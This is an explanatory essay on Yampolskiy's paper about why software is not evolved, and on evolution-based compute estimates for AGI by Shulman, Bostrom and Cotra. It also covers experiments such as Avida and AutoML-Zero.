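# Yampolskiy's "Why We Do Not Evolve Software?" and evolution-based arguments about AGI

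## What Yampolskiy's 2018 paper asks and answers

In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, asked why programmers still write software by hand when computers can imitate natural selection, the process that produced every living thing. He answered that evolving software requires a search too large for any current or foreseeable computer.

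The paper grew out of a joke. On 1 April 2016, Yampolskiy announced on social media that Google was laying off programmers because evolving neural networks would now write and update its software. A few journalists asked him for interviews. He wondered why the joke was not obvious to them, looked for an explanation of why nobody evolves software, found no definitive one and wrote the paper.

The answer also matters for estimates of how hard it would be to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in virtually all kinds of thinking. Several writers have based such estimates on the fact that evolution produced human intelligence without a designer. If a computer could repeat evolution's search, the computation required would set an upper limit on the difficulty of AGI. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom worked through this reasoning in 2012, and Ajeya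 Cotra built a version of it into a forecast in 2020. Yampolskiy's evidence weighs against expecting AGI from this method, because if evolutionary search cannot write a modest program, there is some reason to doubt that it will produce AGI.

### How a program evolves

An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varies a population of candidate solutions, scores them with a rule called the fitness function, and keeps the better ones. Genetic programming, which the computer scientist John Koza popularised in the 1990s, is an evolutionary algorithm whose candidates are programs.

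*AI Programmer* (Becker and Gottschlich, 2017) describes a small example, a system that evolves programs in a language of only eight instructions, such as "add one to the current number" and "print the current number as a character". The system starts with random strings of instructions, runs each one, and compares its output with a target text, one character at a time. Each character earns 256 points, minus the difference between its code number and that of the target character.

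Suppose the target is "hi", for which a perfect answer scores 512. Computers store g, h and i as 103, 104 and 105, so a program that prints "hg" is two away from the target and scores 510. If a random change makes it print "hh", the score rises to 511, and one more such change completes the word. Programs with high scores are more likely to leave offspring, which inherit some of a parent's instructions, with a few random changes.

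### What would count as evolved software

Yampolskiy makes a narrower claim than his title suggests, which is that nobody has evolved non-trivial software from scratch without human help. He defines non-trivial software as a program that would take an average experienced programmer at least an hour to write. He prefers time to length because a long program can contain very little. For example, a thousand copies of one line contain no more information than that line and the number of copies. "From scratch" means that the search can't start from an existing version of the software, though it may use existing code libraries.

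"Without human help" is the vaguest condition. Yampolskiy explains it only for the human side of the comparison, where the hour of work can be done by a programmer alone or by a team doing equivalent work, such as two people who need at least 40 minutes each. He does not say whether writing the fitness function counts as help. Someone has to write one for every run, so a strict reader could rule out any success in advance.

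Yampolskiy used these conditions to examine surveys of the field and its best-known results. He found improved solutions to particular problems but no newly engineered software. Koza, for instance, had reported that a 28.8-day run on a thousand-node machine yielded two patentable inventions. Yampolskiy attributes such gains to more computing, much as one would expect from random search.

His main example is AI Programmer, which needed 5,700 generations to print "hi" and 6,057,200 to print "I love all humans". The winning code for "hi" ended in stray instructions and unmatched brackets. He suggests that "Brute Forcing Strings" would have been a fair title.

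Yampolskiy's verdict is a little unkind, because he leaves out other programs that Becker and Gottschlich evolved. One reverses whatever text the user types (2,600 generations, 49 seconds), one prints the Fibonacci sequence up to 233 (151,900 generations, about six hours), and one is for turning XML into JSON, two common data formats (820,900 generations). His two strings are also not directly comparable, since the fitness function for the longer one additionally rewarded an output of exactly the right length. Fitness scores guided the search, so it was not brute force. There are about 10^41 possible strings of 17 characters, and a desktop computer could try only a tiny fraction of them in the ten hours that the run took. Still, Becker and Gottschlich themselves put their programs at about the level of a novice, so the additional programs do not overturn his verdict.

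Yampolskiy also treats the evidence as a test of theory. He imagines Darwin making his discovery today with full knowledge of computer science, and lists what Darwin might have predicted.

| Imagined prediction | Role | Verdict for 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated evolution will produce artifacts about as complex as nature's | Supports the theory | False |
| If long runs keep producing non-trivial results, scientists will run them for ever | Supports the theory | False |
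| Representative simulations will not produce results like nature's | Counts against it | True |
| Researchers will be unable to evolve software or other complex or novel artifacts | Counts against it | True |
| Nobody will run evolutionary algorithms long-term, because the results soon stop improving | Counts against it | True |
| Educated people will know the longest-running evolutionary algorithm and the most complex evolved one | Sign of public success | False |
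| Schoolchildren will know the most complex digital organism | Sign of public success | False |

The seven verdicts are less damning than they look. Several repeat the same observation, that no simulation has produced anything like the complexity of an organism, and the last two measure fame.

### Ten explanations

Why, then, the failure? The published paper considers ten explanations, four more than the draft of October 2018.

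Two of the explanations Yampolskiy considers blame the researchers. One is that the programmers were incompetent, but he thinks it highly unlikely that thousands of scientists all failed to implement Darwin's idea correctly. The other is that their algorithms misrepresent evolution. He replies that, if so, the theory lacks the detail needed to test it, and those who have a better specification should simulate it.

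He dismisses another four because human programmers face the same difficulty and write software anyway:

- A fitness function for a complex product may be as hard to write as the product itself.
- No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever halt. A time limit deals with this in practice, and AI Programmer has one.
- Evolved programs come without a proof of correctness, as does most human software.
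- Evolved solutions often satisfy the letter of a specification and miss its spirit, which human software does too.

The reply works for halting and correctness but is weak for fitness functions. A human programmer can read and understand a specification, whereas an evolutionary algorithm has only fitness scores to guide it, so those scores must reward partial progress at every stage. Yampolskiy partly concedes this later, when he asks how an operating system could be scored without human users and warns that using them would slow each generation enormously.

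Another possible explanation is that simulated environments are too simple. Yampolskiy answers that the internet and virtual worlds such as Second Life are more complex than the early Earth was, and that greater realism would require more computing power. This explanation therefore largely reduces to the one he favours, insufficient resources. His explanation has precedents in speech recognition and neural networks, which both had workable algorithms for years before hardware was powerful enough.

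Two explanations remain. Yampolskiy says it is possible that software design is unsuited to evolution because no gradual path of improvement leads to a working program. The other explanation is that the Darwinian algorithm itself is incomplete or wrong, which he calls an extraordinary claim that nobody should entertain before discarding all the others.

### The size of the search

His argument that resources are insufficient is partly mathematical. There are 2^n possible candidates of n bits, so each extra bit doubles the number. At 100 bits, roughly a dozen characters of text, there are about 10^30 candidates.

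The number of candidates alone does not determine how long a search will take. Lehre and Oliveto (2017), in *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms*, describe two toy problems with the same 2^n candidates and the same solution, the string of all ones. OneMax scores a string by its number of ones, while Needle gives every string except the solution a score of zero. A very simple evolutionary algorithm can search either one by keeping a single string, flipping each bit with probability 1/n, and accepting the new string if it scores at least as well.

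On OneMax, when k bits are wrong, the chance of correcting one of them and changing nothing else is at least k/(en), where e is about 2.718. The expected wait is therefore at most en/k tries. Adding the waits for k = n down to k = 1 gives a total of at most en(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), or about 1,400 tries for 100 bits. On Needle, failed tries don't show which bits are wrong, so the algorithm needs something like 10^30 tries.

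Real programs show the same split. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (Lissovoi and Oliveto, 2020) reviews proofs that a simple form of genetic programming can efficiently evolve a conjunction of n inputs (true only if all of them are true) but not their parity (true if an odd number of them are). The difference depends on whether a partial solution scores better than a useless one. For parity it doesn't, because a program that computes the parity of all the inputs but one is right exactly half the time, the same as a coin toss.

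Yampolskiy draws another limit from the theory of Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. An evolutionary run on an ordinary computer usually takes its random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, a fixed calculation whose output only looks random. The whole run is then one deterministic program, so the complexity of its output can't exceed the program's length by more than a constant. He quotes the conclusion that larger populations and longer runs must therefore eventually stop producing new solutions.

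The bound itself is sound, but it constrains very little. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the general form:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

Here f is the procedure, x is the data that goes into it, and c is a constant. Any data from outside raises the bound, whether it comes from test cases, a library of existing code or measurements of the physical world. Randomness counts as outside data too. A string of n coin tosses almost always has a complexity close to n, so the bound no longer limits a search that draws on physical noise. Random bits are useless without selection, but an evolutionary algorithm supplies it. Biological evolution had both sources of outside data, in random mutation and the environment.

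Even a closed search can produce more than one might expect. Finzi and colleagues point to AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone. Its algorithm and the rules are short, so the trained system has low Kolmogorov complexity, yet it plays at a superhuman level and holds megabytes of learned information. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure the computing needed to get from the short description to the useful result, and the whole difficulty lies in that computing. Longer runs can also keep producing new output, since a program of a few lines can count upwards forever without repeating a number.

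### How much computing evolution did

The rest of the case relies on estimates of how much computation evolution itself performed. Computation is usually measured in FLOPs, or arithmetic operations, and its speed in FLOP/s, or operations per second. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The ten fastest supercomputers of 2018 ran at between 10^16 and about 10^17 FLOP/s.

Yampolskiy's estimate for the biosphere relies on Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015). *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* puts the amount of DNA at 5.3 × 10^37 base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. If cells were transcribing all of it at once, at 30 letters a second, they would perform about 10^39 operations per second, some 10^22 times the speed of a leading supercomputer of the day. Landenmark and colleagues note that the share being transcribed at any one time is probably far smaller. The figure is also a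 poor measure of evolutionary search, because transcription is how a cell reads its genes to stay alive, not a trial of a new design.

Yampolskiy quotes a more relevant estimate by Matt Mahoney from Quora. Mahoney assumes that 10^31 cells, each with 10^6 base pairs, replicated every 10^6 seconds for three billion years. That gives 10^48 copy operations, or about 10^50 including transcription and protein synthesis. Mahoney compares this with global computing power of 10^20 operations per second and, assuming a tenfold gain every five years, expects something equally powerful around 2080.

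On these figures, the world's computers would reach the biosphere's average speed in 2080. That speed is 10^33 operations per second, averaged over three billion years, or about 10^17 seconds. The computers would then need another three billion years at that speed to match the biosphere's total computation. To do it in one year, they would have to keep growing at the same rate until the 2120s.

Mahoney's count of cells may also be too high. It implies that about 10^42 cells have ever lived, but *The geologic history of primary productivity* estimates 10^39 to 10^40. Using that estimate would lower the 10^48 by two or three orders of magnitude. The gap would still be enormous, and Yampolskiy adds that one success on Earth does not show that the same effort would succeed again. He also quotes at length from Shulman and Bostrom, who count the activity of animal nerve cells instead of DNA and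 also find the total far out of reach.

### Two diagnoses

Up to this point, the paper's explanation is a shortage of computing power. In his conclusions, Yampolskiy gives a different reason: the space of working programs is very large and discrete, and methods that improve programs step by step fail where fitness does not change smoothly.

These problems need different solutions. If the existing algorithms only lack computing power, they should start to work once the hardware is fast enough, as neural networks did. If there is no gradual path, faster hardware barely helps. On a problem like Needle, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more bits. Researchers would need either fitness functions that reward partial progress or another way of writing programs.

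Yampolskiy points out a difficulty with the discreteness diagnosis in his list of explanations. He thinks that programs solve problems much as animals solve problems in their environments. If gradual paths are missing for programs, they should also be missing for animals, and the accepted account of the origin of species would be wrong. He adopts the diagnosis in his conclusions without returning to this difficulty.

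Yampolskiy quotes a possible explanation from the computer scientists Woodward and Bai, who argued in 2009 that computer code is less robust than genetic code, and so less suited to evolution. Perhaps, then, organisms can change gradually where programs cannot. This would explain the failure to evolve software without casting doubt on Darwin's theory. But the failure would then be a fact about programming languages, and it would no longer be clear what it implies about evolving anything else.

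### What he concludes about AI

Yampolskiy still concludes, as good news, that if complex software seems impossible to evolve, people are unlikely to evolve sophisticated AI agents that would threaten human safety. He has argued elsewhere that programming is "AI-complete", meaning that a machine able to solve it in general would have solved AI as a whole. Genetic programming that mastered programming would therefore amount to AGI, and he sees no experimental evidence of that. He expects AGI to come first. It could then supply an intelligent fitness function that would let genetic programming evolve software. He challenges the field to prove him wrong by evolving non-trivial software from scratch without human help.

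The published version adds one sentence that is not in the draft, in which Yampolskiy says that neuroevolution, the use of evolutionary algorithms to design or train neural networks, remains "a strong possibility" for creating AGI. This is a large exception. The argument from discrete program spaces barely applies to neural networks, because the strengths of their connections are continuous numbers, and a small change to them usually makes a small change in behaviour. His reassurance about dangerous agents therefore covers only those that someone might evolve as program code, not as neural networks.

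## The evolutionary arguments for AGI and the computation they count

Decades before Yampolskiy's paper, other writers had found reason in evolution to be hopeful about machine intelligence. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people mastered it. He argued that the examples of intelligence in nature should likewise give engineers "great confidence" that they can match it "in short order".

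The comparison with evolution is better evidence that AGI is possible than that it is near. Birds showed that flight was possible long before people built a working aeroplane in 1903, and people built it without repeating the evolution of wings.

The philosopher David Chalmers put the argument more formally in 2010, with two premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
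2. If evolution can do this, people can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and few scientists would dispute the first, so the argument's soundness depends on the second. That premise doesn't specify whether people would rerun evolution on a computer or use some quite different method. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, make a separate argument for each possibility.

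### Two arguments from evolution

The argument from problem difficulty treats evolution's success as evidence about the size of the task, whatever method engineers use:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
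4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably build it before too long.

"Non-hard" means a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, so most planets with life also develop intelligence. If intelligence is instead hard to evolve, evolution on Earth was extraordinarily lucky.

Shulman and Bostrom accept the first premise and are willing to grant the fourth. They worry about the third because it relies on optimism about engineers that evolution does not justify. Too much optimism also makes the argument pointless, since sufficiently clever engineers could solve even problems that blind search cannot. The argument is therefore useful mainly to people who are moderately optimistic about engineers, believing they can match evolution but still wanting to know how hard the problem was to solve by evolution.

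The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps the first two premises and replaces the others with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the optimisation by which natural selection produced human intelligence. The conclusion is that evolutionary algorithms will then produce comparable results, including human-level intelligence.

This second argument depends much less on engineers' ingenuity, and its hardware premise can be checked with rough calculations. Yampolskiy's evidence threatens mainly this argument, because the failures of evolutionary search are weak evidence about engineers who use other methods.

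### Shulman and Bostrom's estimate

Shulman and Bostrom's estimate leaves out much of what evolution did. A large share of evolution's work may have gone into the molecules that supply cells with energy, but engineers don't need to reinvent these because computers run on electricity. The estimate starts with nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old.

It also counts neurons rather than animals. Scoring the candidates is usually the part of an evolutionary algorithm that takes the most computation, and scoring a creature for intelligence would plausibly require simulating its brain as it grows and learns.

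Most of the neurons Shulman and Bostrom count belong to insects. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. They give each one the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, which is deliberately generous, since many small insects may have only a few thousand. That makes 10^24 neurons, which they multiply by ten to cover birds, mammals, small crustaceans and other animals, for a total of 10^25. Humans hardly affect this total, because before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 people, with fewer than 10^11 neurons each.

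To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, a computer would have to run all these neurons 10^9 times faster than life:

speed needed = 10^25 neurons × FLOP/s per neuron × 10^9

The computation needed to simulate each neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes. Multiplying the speed by the number of seconds in a year, about 3 × 10^7, gives the total computation for a year.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed (FLOP/s) | Total for the year (FLOP) |
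|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple single neuron | 10^3 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Realistic electrical behaviour (Hodgkin-Huxley) | about 10^6 | 10^40 | 3 × 10^47 |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 3 × 10^50 to 3 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. Their inputs yield the upper figure, but the lower one should be 10^34, a thousand times higher than printed.

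The correction supports Shulman and Bostrom's claim that a century of growth in computing power would not be enough. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. A century at that pace adds 15 orders of magnitude and reaches 10^31 FLOP/s, which would make the least demanding simulation feasible on the printed range. On the corrected range, that simulation would become feasible after about 120 years, and the most detailed one after nearly 190.

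All this assumes that engineers would copy evolution, waste included, and Shulman and Bostrom list many ways in which evolution was wasteful:

- Natural selection did not aim at intelligence. It spent much of its power on other traits, such as the endless contest between immune systems and parasites.
- Intelligence has costs, including more energy and slower maturation, which often outweigh the benefits. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may not live long enough for learning to pay off.
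- Evolution gets stuck on designs that no small change can improve. An engineer could notice this and adjust the search, or set a smooth series of harder and harder intelligence tests.
- Lethal mutations keep recurring, and evolution does not exploit the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects.

Shulman and Bostrom say nobody knows whether engineers could reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude by avoiding all this. The conclusion depends almost entirely on which figure is right. A reduction of 25 orders of magnitude would bring the least demanding simulation down to 10^9 FLOP/s, which a laptop could already manage in 2012, but a reduction of five would leave it at 10^29 FLOP/s, still 13 orders of magnitude beyond the K computer.

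Without an estimate of the savings, Shulman and Bostrom cannot support the hardware premise, so they rely instead on the argument from problem difficulty. Yampolskiy, who quotes their estimate, agrees with them up to this point. But Shulman and Bostrom think that evolution's success should still raise people's confidence in human-level AI, whereas Yampolskiy is wary of generalising from a single success.

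### Cotra's evolution anchor

Eight years later, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used a similar calculation in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). She forecast when someone would be able to afford the computation to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. She considered six hypotheses about how much computation that would take, each tied to a biological quantity such as the size of the human genome or the activity of one human brain from birth to adulthood.

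The evolution anchor is the most demanding of the six. It is the hypothesis that training would take about as much computation as all animal brains performed from the first neurons to modern humans, because human-designed algorithms would be about as efficient as natural selection. Cotra multiplies three rough numbers:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s each × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

The typical animal in this calculation is a nematode, a tiny worm. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes are alive at any time. The best-studied species has about 7,500 connections between its neurons, which Cotra converts to roughly 10^4 FLOP/s per worm. Today's seven billion people, at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, perform nearly as much computation as all the nematodes. But for most of the past there were few humans or none, while the number of tiny animals probably stayed about the same.

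In the same unit, Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is very close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, 3 × 10^41. Both estimates put the world's brains at 10^25 FLOP/s and differ only in the length of time they count. The agreement is partly luck, since one estimate counts mainly insects and the other mainly worms. The computation needed to simulate each neuron is still just as uncertain, and a more detailed model would raise the total by up to ten orders of magnitude.

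Cotra thought that this much computation might become affordable within the century, whereas Shulman and Bostrom thought it out of reach. They differed mainly because she allowed for better algorithms and higher spending as well as cheaper computing. The blog post *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, by a writer known as Meandering Moose, breaks down the growth she projected over 30 years into about 3.5 orders of magnitude from cheaper computing, another 3.5 from better algorithms, and about six from higher spending. Shulman and Bostrom's rate of hardware progress gives only about 4.5 orders of magnitude in the same period. On Cotra's projections, the evolution anchor has an even chance of being affordable by around 2090.

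Cotra could also have lowered her estimate of 10^41, because she thought it fairly easy to improve on evolution. Natural populations were probably far larger than an efficient search needs, and survival in the wild is a noisy test of ability. But she also suspected that the estimate was too low in other ways. It leaves out whatever came before true neurons, and for the simplest animals, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. She let the two errors offset each other and called this "an easy fudge".

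### An upper limit?

Cotra's forecast gives the evolution anchor only 10% of the weight. The five hypotheses that require less computation share 80%, and the last 10% covers the possibility that even evolution's computation would not be enough. She assumed that in that case transformative AI would not arrive this century. She was therefore about 90% confident that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough with the algorithms of 2020, and thought 75% would also be defensible.

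Many readers nevertheless treat the anchor as an upper limit on the difficulty of AGI. This use is more ambitious because the anchor then has to be high enough, and each order of magnitude by which it falls short could delay the date by years. In the weighted forecast, the anchor is only one of seven possibilities, so it could be wrong by a few orders of magnitude without changing the result much.

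Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defends a loose version of this use in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He concedes most criticisms of Cotra's method. He doubts that anyone will build transformative AI by blind trial and error on an enormous scale, and he accepts that computing power is probably not the only obstacle. He still finds the method useful for judging which forecasts would be surprising.

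Cotra projects that by 2100 someone could afford to perform as many computations as all animals in history combined. Researchers would also have had 80 years to find better algorithms, collect data and solve any other problems. Karnofsky therefore puts the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about two in three, and has trouble understanding anyone who puts it below one in three.

This is a reasonable way to use a rough number, because it doesn't depend on anyone rerunning evolution. But the argument depends mostly on the 80 years of research, whose results nobody can calculate. The computation sets a limit only if researchers also have an algorithm that can turn it into intelligence. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note filed under the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, makes the same objection, warning that the ideas of the day might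 not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power.

Yampolskiy's evidence matters here too, because 10^41 FLOP might buy very little if the search is much less efficient than natural selection.

### What to count

Critics of the anchor have mostly argued about the narrower question of whether Cotra counted the right things. Ahuja and Schmidt collect the main criticisms in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft that grew out of a 2023 mentorship programme. They point out that critics often fail to distinguish the computation that evolution used from the computation that people would need to produce intelligence by a similar process.

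In *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, Nuño Sempere argued that a simulation of evolution has to include the surroundings as well as the brains, because neurons respond to what happens around them. The Go-playing program AlphaGo, for example, could not have learned without something to keep track of the board. Sempere did not know how detailed the simulated world would have to be. His example of a simple world was the video game Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and his example of a demanding one was a planet with a realistic atmosphere.

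Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running Minecraft's hardware for a billion years would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and that running the hardware for one existing simulation of the atmosphere for as long would take 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible compared with a rate of 10^25 FLOP/s and a total of 10^41 FLOP. However, each figure covers only a single, coarse world. A weather model, for example, does not simulate the food that a worm would need.

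Defenders of the anchor have replied that the simulation could use an extra 4 × 10^24 FLOP on the environment for every simulated second and hardly change the total. Divided over the Earth's surface, this gives every ten-metre square nearly 10^12 FLOP/s, about the power of a good graphics card. That seems ample for large animals. But divided among the 10^21 worms, it gives each only 4,000 FLOP/s. If simulating each worm's surroundings took as much computation as running Minecraft, the total would rise to about 5 × 10^48 FLOP.

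Cotra's estimate counts only the worms' brains. Anyone who leaves the worms out of the environment because they don't matter much for the evolution of intelligence should also leave them out of the brain count and redo the estimate with different animals.

A better answer is that engineers would design an artificial environment instead of copying the natural one. Shulman and Bostrom had already considered the objection that the environment must be realistic. They thought it more efficient to design one that rewards abstract reasoning and general problem-solving instead of, say, fast instincts. Cotra likewise expects an environment to need much less computation to run than the AI system that learns in it. This is plausible, but it is a judgement that a simpler environment would be enough, and evolution provides no example of intelligence arising in one. Sempere himself thought his objection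 should change most people's forecasts by only 0.1% to 10%.

Jennifer Lin, whose review Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, raises a problem that more computing power would not solve. Evolution searched a space of possible brains whose wiring can change during an animal's life, and nobody knows how to specify a comparable space for a computer to search. A simulation would also need bodies of some kind to connect each brain to its world.

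*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* goes further and argues that brains have no special status. Natural selection changes DNA, and an animal's brain activity affects the next generation only by influencing survival and reproduction, as do its heart, its gut and the weather. On this view, a true upper limit has to include every relevant molecule.

The post assumes 10^28 atoms per person, 10^10 people, a factor of 10^6 for all other life and the environment, and one operation per atom per second for 10^16 seconds. It gives the result as 10^70, but these inputs multiply to 10^60, and Ahuja and Schmidt also correct the figure to 10^60. The corrected figure is still 10^19 times Cotra's estimate.

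The exact exponent matters little because the inputs are close to arbitrary. One operation per atom per second is far too low for a real molecular simulation, as acknowledged in the post, and the factor of 10^6 has no stated basis. The post correctly distinguishes brain activity from evolutionary search, but that distinction doesn't mean engineers would have to simulate every atom. An atom-level estimate gives the computation needed for an exact copy of evolution, which nobody proposes to make.

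A third approach, Ege Erdil's calculation as described by Ahuja and Schmidt, treats the Earth as a computer that runs on sunlight. The planet receives about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, and erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as the Landauer limit. Together, these two figures cap the computation that could have taken place. Erdil then allows for the inefficiency of real physical systems and for energy that played no part in evolution, and arrives at 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

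Ahuja and Schmidt replace the theoretical minimum with human efficiency. They assume that people get more computation out of a joule than the Earth does on average, since most sunlight only warms the planet or bounces back into space. They obtain an upper limit of 6 × 10^40 FLOP if they count only the brain's energy consumption, or 2 × 10^40 if they count the whole body's. Both figures are slightly below Cotra's 10^41, and Ahuja and Schmidt conclude that they have narrowed the range.

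These limits appear to cover one year of sunlight instead of a billion. A billion years of sunlight comes to 4 × 10^33 joules. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so at Cotra's 10^15 FLOP/s it performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, the sunlight would power 2 × 10^47 FLOP, over a million times more than the supposed maximum. Their ceiling based on the Landauer limit seems to contain the same error. It is 6 × 10^46 FLOP, but Erdil's starting figure for a single year is already 10^47 bit erasures.

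If a factor of 10^9 is missing, the two limits become 6 × 10^49 and 2 × 10^49 FLOP, which are consistent with Cotra's estimate but far too high to make it more precise. Even a correct energy limit would not answer Sempere's objection, because simulating a physical process can take much more energy than the process itself. Simulating a falling raindrop, for example, requires computation that the raindrop does not perform.

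## Whether evolutionary search can write complex programs

Computing power on this scale is useful only if an evolutionary algorithm can use it to produce something complex. Programs are a good test because researchers have tried to evolve them for decades and can easily check the results. Yampolskiy's conditions were that the program would take a programmer an hour to write, and that it evolved from scratch and without human help. No experiment clearly meets all three conditions, but some come much closer than AI Programmer, his main example.

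### Rewards for partial success

The best evidence on gradual paths comes from Avida, a virtual world in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. The physicist Christoph Adami began developing it at Caltech in the 1990s. According to *Digital Evolution*, he wanted to experiment on programs the way the biologist Richard Lenski experimented on bacteria. In 2003 Lenski, Adami and two colleagues used Avida to study how a complex function evolves.

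The function, EQU, takes two strings of bits and marks the positions where they match. Avida's only logic instruction was NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. The shortest known program for EQU needed 19 instructions. The first programs could copy themselves but do no logic. A program that computed any of nine logic functions got extra processing time, which let it copy itself faster. Programs got more time for harder functions, and the most for EQU.

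EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50 populations, only EQU earned a reward, and it never evolved, even though these populations tried more programs on average. EQU still evolved in some populations when any one of the simpler functions earned no reward, so no single simpler function was essential.

Program code can therefore contain gradual paths to complex functions, so its discreteness alone does not rule out evolving software. But EQU would take a programmer far less than an hour to write, since most programming languages can express it in one line. The researchers also wrote the self-copying ancestor and chose the rewards. *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures*, a later paper on digital evolution, acknowledges that ordinary evolutionary algorithms tend to produce solutions of limited complexity, although these algorithms rival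 human designers at some tasks, such as patching bugs.

Avida also helps settle an argument about fitness functions. On the Peaceful Science forum, one critic of Yampolskiy's paper blamed the failure to evolve complex software on the difficulty of writing a fitness function for it. Yampolskiy answers that human programmers and biological evolution both succeed despite this difficulty, but the critic pointed out that programmers don't rely on evolutionary search.

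The critic is right about programmers, and Avida produced 23 successes under one set of rewards and none under another, with nothing else changed. The comparison with biological evolution is harder to dismiss, since nobody wrote a fitness function for nature. But in nature, partial success often brings a benefit automatically. An animal that sees slightly better than its rivals may leave more offspring, whereas a payroll program that is slightly closer to working is still useless to its owner, so someone has to decide how much credit it deserves.

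Genetic programming usually gives this credit through test cases. One popular method, lexicase selection, chooses each parent by going through the cases in random order and keeping only the candidates that do best on each. A program that handles a few difficult cases can then be chosen even if its average score is poor.

Even so, the field's benchmark problems are still fairly simple. In 2021 Thomas Helmuth and Peter Kelly published PSB2, a set of 25 problems taken largely from programming exercises and college courses, because researchers had outgrown an earlier set. One of the problems is FizzBuzz, a common interview question that involves replacing certain numbers with words. An experienced programmer could solve most of the problems in well under an hour each.

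In 2022 Dominik Sobania and colleagues compared published genetic programming results on both sets with those of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on a language model. The two solved a similar share of the problems, but genetic programming needed many test cases and much more time, and its programs were often bloated and hard to read. Language models have improved a great deal since then.

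### Learning algorithms from empty programs

Two years after Yampolskiy's paper, *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) posed a stronger challenge to it by evolving programs that learn from examples. Evolution started from empty programs and could use 65 basic operations, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a matrix by a vector. The researchers left out calculus, so a program that learned by following gradients, as neural networks usually do, had to evolve the necessary calculation.

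Each candidate had one part that set up its memory, one that made predictions, and one that adjusted the memory once given the right answer. A candidate's fitness was its accuracy on new examples. In each cycle the algorithm picked ten candidates at random, copied the best, usually mutated the copy, and discarded the oldest member of the population. A mutation could add or remove an instruction, change one of an instruction's inputs or constants, or randomise a whole part.

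The first experiments measured how rare good programs are. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, only about one random program in 10^7 did as well as a standard method. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on this task, and its advantage grew on harder ones. On nonlinear problems, random search found nothing, while evolution rediscovered a two-layer neural network together with backpropagation, the standard way of training one. These results do not fit Yampolskiy's comparison of the field's progress with random search.

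The researchers made the neural network experiment easier by allowing only the operations that such a network needs and fixing the length of each part of the program. They removed these restrictions in a larger experiment, in which candidates had to distinguish between pairs of categories of small images. It used 10,000 processes for five days. At the reported rate of 2,000 to 10,000 candidates per second for each process, a run would get through roughly 10^13 candidates, including duplicates.

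In 13 of 20 runs, the best candidate outperformed a two-layer network designed by hand. The best program overall reached 84.1% accuracy on the full-size images, compared with 82.2% for the hand-designed network. It had evolved several techniques that researchers already knew, such as adding noise to the inputs and combining weights from different stages of training.

Further runs, with a restricted set of operations, compared a basic evolutionary search with an improved one. The improvements included exchanging candidates between processes, recognising programs that behave identically, and stopping evaluation of weak candidates early. The table shows the share of runs that beat a simple neural network.

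| Processes | Basic search | Improved search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 53% |

A hundred times more hardware hardly helped the basic search but helped the improved one a great deal. Yampolskiy's two diagnoses, too little computing power and a search space without gradual paths, are less separate than they seem, because the benefit of more hardware depends on how the search is designed.

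AutoML-Zero meets the condition of starting from scratch better than any other well-known example. Whether its programs are non-trivial is debatable, because Yampolskiy's definition does not specify what the average programmer already knows. The rediscovered neural network is only 14 instructions long in its tidied form. A programmer who knows the subject could write it in minutes, but one who had to invent backpropagation would need much longer than an hour.

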